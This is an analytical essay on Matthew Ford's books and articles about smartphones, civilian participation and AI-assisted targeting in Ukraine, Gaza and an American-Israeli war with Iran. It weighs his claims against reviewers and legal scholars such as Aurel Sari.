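Ford and Hoskins finished the book before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The US Marine Corps' Krulak Center interviewed them about the book when the war was less than a month old, and Ford later recalled asking himself how much of it would turn out to be wrong now that there was a conventional land war in Europe. He spent that month checking the book's claims against the footage in his social media feeds and trying to work out where the footage came from. He decided "we weren't that wrong". Reviewers agreed with him in part. Timcke thought much of what was happening in Ukraine validated the book, and mentioned the hobbyists counting destroyed vehicles from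 photographs.

Ford and Hoskins made their case in a talk for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, on 10 June 2022. In RUSI's summary, *Recording*, they call Ukraine "the most connected war in history" and describe civilians using phones to help the armed forces choose targets and assess the damage afterwards. They estimate that 85 per cent of Ukrainians had an active mobile-broadband subscription. In the talk that NSI summarised, later the same month, they put smartphone ownership at 61 per cent. The figures are compatible if the first counts SIM cards, since one person may have several.

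That second talk also complicates their account of algorithms. They said that Telegram, the app both sides used most, is not driven by an algorithm as other social media are. Ukrainians used it to record Russian troop movements, and to identify dead Russian soldiers and contact their families. If people were seeing the war out of context on Telegram, the users who chose and forwarded the posts were largely responsible. Ford and Hoskins expected armies in future wars to make disabling phones a priority. They also returned to the problem of their 2017 article, because historians and perhaps war crimes tribunals already had years' worth of footage, scattered across many platforms, to sort out.

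Russia's invasion of Ukraine is harder to reconcile with their theory of what war is for. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose work officers still study, defined war as an act of force to make an enemy do one's will, and as a continuation of politics by other means. Ford and Hoskins explicitly reject Clausewitzian definitions and write that war is now "principally about managing the attention of populations". But in 2022 Russia sent columns of tanks towards Kyiv to make Ukraine do its will, which closely fits Clausewitz's definition. Ford and Hoskins do say that they are not offering a complete theory of war, and Timcke found the book "more suggestive than it first appears" despite its emphatic tone. Even so, their evidence supports a more modest conclusion, that attention has become a bigger part of war.

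Huminski called *Radical War* one of the most thought-provoking books he had read that year, but he held to the Clausewitzian view that war's nature stays the same while its character changes. He complained that Ford and Hoskins blur tactics and strategy, as if locating a gun by its crew's phone signals were the same kind of act as buying advertisements to sway an American election. He also disputed their view that armies want to move faster because they are competing over the story of the war, and attributed it to the fighting instead. By one estimate he cites, Russian guns in Ukraine took up to 30 minutes to answer enemy fire by traditional methods but less than five with a drone, which gives opposing gunners good reason to move quickly regardless of what people post online.

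In *When the smartphone replaces the rifle*, Gavin O'Toole recommended *Radical War* to readers of the *Morning Star*, a British socialist newspaper. He praised its foresight about Moscow's use of social media but found it dense in places. His main objection was that it covers how people see wars but not why wars happen, which he explains by class interests and capitalism. That explanation is too simple, since people fought wars long before capitalism, but the omission is real. *Weapon of Choice* describes many people who had their own reasons for wanting a particular rifle, whereas *Radical War* relies more on technology to explain events, which makes it harder to see who wanted what.

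Timcke ended by asking how the two sides in a war agree to stop fighting if they no longer share even a rough account of what the war is about. He says Ford and Hoskins leave this question unanswered.

In February 2023 the pair returned to the Marine Corps' podcast to discuss the first year of the war in Ukraine (Krulak Center, *Radical War in Ukraine*, 2023). They wrote their next books separately, but Ford sits on the advisory board of Hoskins's five-year study of digital participation in war, which WARSHARE's *About* dates to 2025–30. In 2022 he and Hoskins had already written that people with smartphones "have become part of the machinery of war", though Ford did not yet have a large war in which to observe this. He therefore draws too neat a distinction when he now says that *Radical War* was about how digital media represent war and that his third book is about how they also change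 the fighting.

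## What has Ford argued since about smartphones, civilians and AI in war?

Since 2022 Ford has argued that smartphones change how people fight wars as well as how they see them. Civilians with phones now help armies find targets. In 2026 Ford also wrote about the AI that American forces use to process the resulting data.

Ford set out his argument in "From innovation to participation", a 2024 article in *International Affairs*. The title describes his own shift from studying how armies adopt weapons to studying how civilians take part in war. Ford calls Ukraine the first conventional war in an entirely connected information environment. The internet has stayed on, and soldiers and civilians use phones to locate enemy columns, control the drones that find the range for artillery, and film the damage. He thinks this goes well beyond what connectivity made possible in Syria, Tigray or Mali.

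Ford calls this "participative warfare", meaning war in which civilians take part through phones, apps and online platforms. He also includes people who never chose to help. Companies and governments can already track individual phones, though the law limits how they do it in peacetime. During a conventional war they have reasons to get round those limits, and an ordinary phone then becomes another sensor for the people choosing targets. "Participative" is an odd word for this, since a woman whose phone an army is tracking hasn't joined in anything.

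### The book and "the stack"

*War in the Smartphone Age* came out in Britain in June 2025 and in the United States that September. According to Hurst's contents list, Ford starts with what people see of a war on their phones, goes on to the infrastructure behind the phones and the kill chain, and ends with participative and "accelerated" war.

The early chapters are about being misled. In the August 2025 podcast by Sherman and colleagues, Ford gave drone footage as an example. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, but the clips online came from drones that had hit something, so viewers overrated the weapon. He also described trying to trace a video of a Ukrainian phoning a Russian mother to tell her that her son was dead. Someone had apparently uploaded it in Russia, and it then passed through China and a Reddit post in India before somebody tagged him in it on Twitter.

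Ford then tested what an ordinary person can find out. For the British government, he and a small team tried to produce intelligence from publicly available information, known as open-source intelligence, without specialist software. He says they worked to the American intelligence community's standards, though the process was slow. He thinks Hamas used similar methods to prepare its 7 October 2023 attack on Israel.

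That attack is also his main example of "the stack", his term for the layers of infrastructure a phone relies on, from undersea cables and masts to satellites. Ford told Sherman that the stack is the "real battle space" of the century. Hamas attacked the Israeli army's surveillance and communications to slow its response, but left the civilian mobile network alone. Its fighters needed the network themselves, and had switched on 400 Israeli SIM cards the night before. Leaving it running also meant that Israelis would broadcast the attack live. In his review of the book for *Militaire Spectator*, the Dutch officer Peter Schrijver (2026) recounts that Israel later used its control of the network in Gaza to restrict the internet but allow 2G phone calls, partly to listen to them, and used what it collected for targeting.

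The SIM cards are good evidence that Hamas planned to use the Israeli network, but not that it spared the network so that victims would film their own deaths. Ford infers that motive from the result. Calling the stack the real battle space is also an exaggeration, because Hamas still had to send armed men through a fence. Ford was more careful when he told the Swedish Defence University that war is "still about tanks, bombs and trenches", with a "digital overlay".

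### From a phone to a strike

In March 2022 a civilian flying a hobby drone near Brovary, outside Kyiv, spotted a Russian armoured column and alerted the Ukrainian army through a WhatsApp group. Artillery and anti-tank missiles then hit the column and killed a regimental commander, Colonel Andrei Zakharov. Schrijver, who retells the case from the book, says it stopped the Russian advance on Kyiv from the north-east. Ford adds that the Ukrainians knocked out the Russians' communications vehicles, so the Russians had to talk over the Ukrainian mobile network, where anyone could listen.

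Ukraine has since made such reporting routine. Its Ministry of Digital Transformation launched eVorog, which Ford calls an app. *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues, 2025) describes it more accurately as a Telegram chatbot. People who see Russian vehicles can use it to report what they saw and where. Ford says such reports can go to intelligence "fusion cells", where analysts combine several kinds of source. The analysts check whether the vehicles are real, whether they are still there, and whether drone or satellite images match the report. If the report holds up, a commander decides whether the target is worth shelling and which unit should fire.

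A civilian who reports a truck through a chatbot helps with the first steps of the kill chain but has no part in the rest. They may never learn whether anyone fired at the truck, or whether analysts already knew about it from a drone. The man with the drone at Brovary was much closer to the shooting. Ford uses one term for both, though the difference between them matters a good deal in law.

### Does the civilian lose protection?

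Ford asks whether civilians who contribute to targeting lose their protection under the laws of war, and what responsibility app developers have when people use their software in combat. He leaves both questions mostly open, but a lawyer answers the first more fully in a collection Ford helped produce.

The collection grew out of a workshop that Ford organised in Washington in January 2024 with Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Carnegie and the Swedish Defence University produced eight articles from it as a series. In the introduction, *The Digital in War*, Feldstein and Ford (2025) treat Ukraine as setting the pace and trace its methods elsewhere. In Myanmar, for example, young rebels built a drone force from 3D-printed frames and old Chinese agricultural drones, and the junta then built a better-equipped one. They write that the boundaries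 between "soldier" and "civilian" have eroded and that the laws of war "have not kept pace".

Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, disagrees with much of this. In *War and Law in a Digital World*, Sari (2025) starts from the existing rule that civilians are protected from attack except "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Using a phone to direct an assault clearly counts as taking a direct part, but using it to rant about the enemy or give money to the war effort does not. Sari accepts that many cases between these are unclear, such as sending the army useful intelligence.

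In its influential but non-binding 2009 guidance on the rule, the International Committee of the Red Cross looks for a direct causal link between the civilian's actions and the harm to the enemy. It counts passing tactical intelligence to attacking forces as direct participation. By that test, the drone pilot at Brovary was a lawful target while he was guiding the attack. The resident who reports a passing truck is a harder case, because several other people have to act before anyone is hurt. The loss of protection is temporary, so neither becomes a soldier.

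Sari's distinction also helps with an example Ford gave Sherman, signmyrocket.com, where a customer pays to have a name written on a Ukrainian bomb and gets a film of it being dropped. Ford says the customer is "involved in the conduct of war". He has a point morally, but if Sari is right about donations, the customer is still legally a civilian. That would be different if the customer chose when to release the bomb. Ford says this might be possible but doesn't show that it has happened.

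Ford and Sari disagree less than they seem to. Ford and Feldstein say that the line has eroded, and Sari agrees that it is "more blurred or porous". Sari argues against the stronger view that the line has gone, which is nearer to what Ford and Hoskins wrote in *Radical War* about a war without bystanders. In *If you are not a soldier by proxy*, an admiring magazine review of the new book, Caldwell (2025) also attributes the stronger view to Ford, taking him to have shown that nobody is a non-participant any more.

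Feldstein and Ford disagree with Sari mainly about what to do when people's behaviour no longer fits the rules. Feldstein and Ford think the law has fallen behind. Sari replies that law exists to change behaviour, so if armies are drawing more civilians into the fighting, perhaps the armies should stop. Sari's argument is stronger, because a rule that stopped applying whenever armies ignored it would protect nobody.

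But Ford has noticed a problem that Sari's categories don't solve. A soldier who sees a woman at a window with a phone can't tell whether she is filming for her sister or helping the artillery find targets. Jack McDonald, in another of the Carnegie articles, warns that armies may break the law in their response to "digital informants", which would also endanger people who have reported nothing. Ljungkvist (2025) discusses governments like Sweden's, which is rebuilding its Cold War system of "total defence" and wants the whole of society involved. She says that governments which encourage digital help from citizens must acknowledge that it may make those citizens legally vulnerable.

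### The companies in the middle

Ford is also listed last of the five authors on the Carnegie article about private technology companies. The other four have worked together on Australian defence research, and the acknowledgements thank Ford for his help, so his share of the writing may be small. Bienvenue and colleagues argue that armies used to define a problem and invite firms to solve it, but that firms such as Palantir, an American data-analysis company, now increasingly tell armies what the ideal battlefield looks like and then sell them the software for it. This argument fits Ford's earlier work, in which he found manufacturers doing something similar with machine guns.

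By February 2024, at least 18 American technology companies were directly supporting Ukraine's war effort or its civilian and humanitarian needs. SpaceX kept soldiers and civilians connected through its Starlink satellites. Bienvenue and colleagues worry that such firms answer to investors and might switch political allegiance if there were more money elsewhere. A firm that keeps control of its software also has power over its customer that a shell manufacturer doesn't. Ukraine responded by expanding Delta, a digital battlefield map that it developed itself and that most of its forces now use. In September 2024 it banned official use of Telegram because Russia might read the data, even though the government had asked citizens to report Russian positions through a Telegram chatbot.

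The five authors are sceptical about AI. Deep-learning systems find patterns and probabilities in data, and much of the data from social media reflects how frightened or angry people felt when they posted it. The authors think software that treats such posts as plain facts could thicken the fog of war. They give no example of a strike that went wrong for this reason, so the warning is plausible but untested. They add that outsiders can do little to verify Palantir's claim that its software is responsible for most Ukrainian targeting.

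### What reviewers made of the book

Reviewers have been kinder to *War in the Smartphone Age* than they were to *Radical War*. Schrijver liked that it looked beyond Ukraine to Ethiopia, Mali and Somalia, and made no serious criticism. The most useful doubts are in *War in the Smartphone Age by Matthew Ford*, a July 2025 review on Wavell Room, a British military website that has also published Ford. The reviewers recommended the book "wholeheartedly", but wondered whether data networks would survive a bigger war in which the enemy tried hard to destroy them, and whether there would be enough energy to run it all. Ukraine's experience is only partly reassuring, since it needed an American company's satellites to stay connected.

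Several reviewers focused on the last chapter, "Accelerated War". *Smartphones shape war in hyperconnected world*, a review in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian think tank, explains that Ford calls war accelerated when the speed of data determines how soon an army can strike what it has found. The reviewer thought this could help Australia, whose 2023 defence review had concluded that the country could no longer count on distance or early warning. Caitlan Fealing, who reviewed the book for the US Army War College in June 2026, also stressed how data from civilians speeds up military decisions.

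The Wavell Room team found the chapter sobering and repeated its comparison between the hundreds of targets NATO struck in Kosovo in 1999 and the hundreds of thousands armies now identify. The comparison exaggerates the change, because identifying a target is much easier than striking it, and NATO's planners also identified more targets than they struck.

Hurst's own page also includes praise from John Arquilla, who called the book an "incisive *tour d'horizon*" in the *Journal of Military History*, and from the reading list of the head of the Royal Air Force. It also carries an endorsement from Feldstein, who is not a neutral judge.

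### AI and the war with Iran

In the August 2025 podcast, Ford said that "the promises of AI haven't come through yet". A few months later, in *Why smartphones warp war*, a 2026 article for *The Spectator*, he described the use of AI in an American air campaign. He reported that American and Israeli forces struck 5,000 targets in the first ten days of their war with Iran, or about one every three minutes. He argued that they could not keep up this pace without processing vast amounts of data, and that AI tools help analysts find patterns faster than people could alone. American commanders had reportedly experimented with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

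Some of the data came from phones that the bodyguards of Iran's leaders carried on duty. The phones' location records helped to reveal where the leaders were. Israeli officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that they had used information from Iranians' social media accounts, checked against other sources, to attack militia checkpoints in Tehran. This is participative warfare, and Iran's government would certainly treat the participants as traitors.

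The figure of 5,000 is weaker evidence of AI's effect than Ford suggests. AI has sped up the listing of targets, but the figure counts targets struck, which also depends on how many aircraft and bombs were available. The planners may have had many of the targets on file for years. Ford himself told Gustav Jönsson in an April 2026 interview, *Unmatched speed*, that the Americans needed older aircraft such as the F-15 and the B-52 to deliver so much ordnance, and could not have done as much damage with only new systems.

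Ford mainly argues that speed is not a strategy. Pete Hegseth, the American Secretary of War, seemed to measure success by sorties flown, bombs dropped and missiles destroyed, much as earlier officials had counted bodies in Vietnam. Ford fears that better detection and faster strikes encourage the belief that hitting enough targets will produce victory, though the Vietnam comparison implies that governments could make this mistake without AI. He also fears that people will lose their part in the decisions that matter. Nate Allen, writing in the Carnegie collection about Ukraine and Nigeria, gives another reason to doubt that speed wins wars: each side adapts to the other's technology, and the result looks like stalemate.

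Ford presents the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon as part of the same problem. He says Anthropic insists that humans stay in the decision-making loop and that AI can't replace military judgement, while officials say they need more freedom to experiment if they are to keep their advantage. Jönsson describes the company's red lines differently, as bans on mass surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. Ford leaves out surveillance, surprisingly, given how much he has written about phone data. The ban on fully autonomous weapons is also narrower than the position he attributes to Anthropic. An officer who approved 500 machine-generated targets a day would still be in the loop, and the weapons would not be fully autonomous, but the officer would have less than three minutes for each target even working 24 hours a day. Anthropic could therefore win the argument over autonomous weapons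 without preventing what worries Ford.

Ford is least convincing on the American missile strike that hit a girls' school in Minab and killed, by his count, at least 170 people. He cites Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights organisation Witness, who said that the strike came after an AI-generated image of military equipment at the school appeared on Instagram. Placed straight after a passage about images that feed targeting systems, this suggests that a fake picture got the school bombed. Ford then says that nobody had yet revealed how the Americans chose the target, and that their investigation was still to come. The timing is not evidence that the image caused the strike, and a mistake in an old target file could have led to the same result. He is more convincing when he says that Grok, the chatbot on X, added to the confusion afterwards.

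He also reports that the White House pressed satellite companies to restrict images of the Middle East, and says this is "not censorship as we have previously known it".

Ford ended the article with three ways the war might go. President Trump might declare success, American aircraft might keep bombing indefinitely to keep Iran off balance, or attention might move to another spectacle, such as the collapse of Cuba. All three could happen together, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong. They also depend almost entirely on Trump. Ford leaves out a negotiated settlement and the possibility that Iran makes the war too expensive to continue, although he told Jönsson in April that cheap, mass-produced equipment often wins wars. He also calls this the first time a superpower has fought in such a connected setting. That is true only if Russia isn't a superpower, but he had called it one on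 Sherman's podcast.

### The AI-WAR network

Ford and his colleague Antoine Bousquet have led AI-WAR, a research network on AI and war, since June 2026, according to the Swedish Defence University's *New research network to explore AI and warfare* (2026). The network has funding from WASP-HS, a Swedish programme for research on the social effects of AI. Its first seminar, on 8 October, paired two people who disagree about Ford's question of who decides. The Swedish Defence University's *Who decides?* (2026) introduces Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who asks who is answerable when an army delegates targeting to a machine, and Keith Dear, a former RAF intelligence officer who thinks machines will make judgements anyway and wants to combine machine and human judgement.

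Recent work on Ukraine suggests that both may be paying too much attention to the machine. Noah Sylvia, in RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (November 2026), argues that AI has contributed less to Ukrainian successes than connecting separate systems and data has. The second AI-WAR seminar, on 13 November, was about the people who operate the drones. According to the Swedish Defence University's *Human in the Loop?* (2026), Olga Matveieva and Vasil Navumau interviewed twelve operators in active combat and found that they spend most of their time on maintenance, repair and coordination. They use a mixture of state purchases, commercial quadcopters and gifts from volunteers, which they must keep adapting to survive jamming and damage. The whole system works less well when the operators are exhausted and recovers when they rest. Twelve interviews is a small sample, but requiring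 a human in the loop would do little good if that person were too tired to think.
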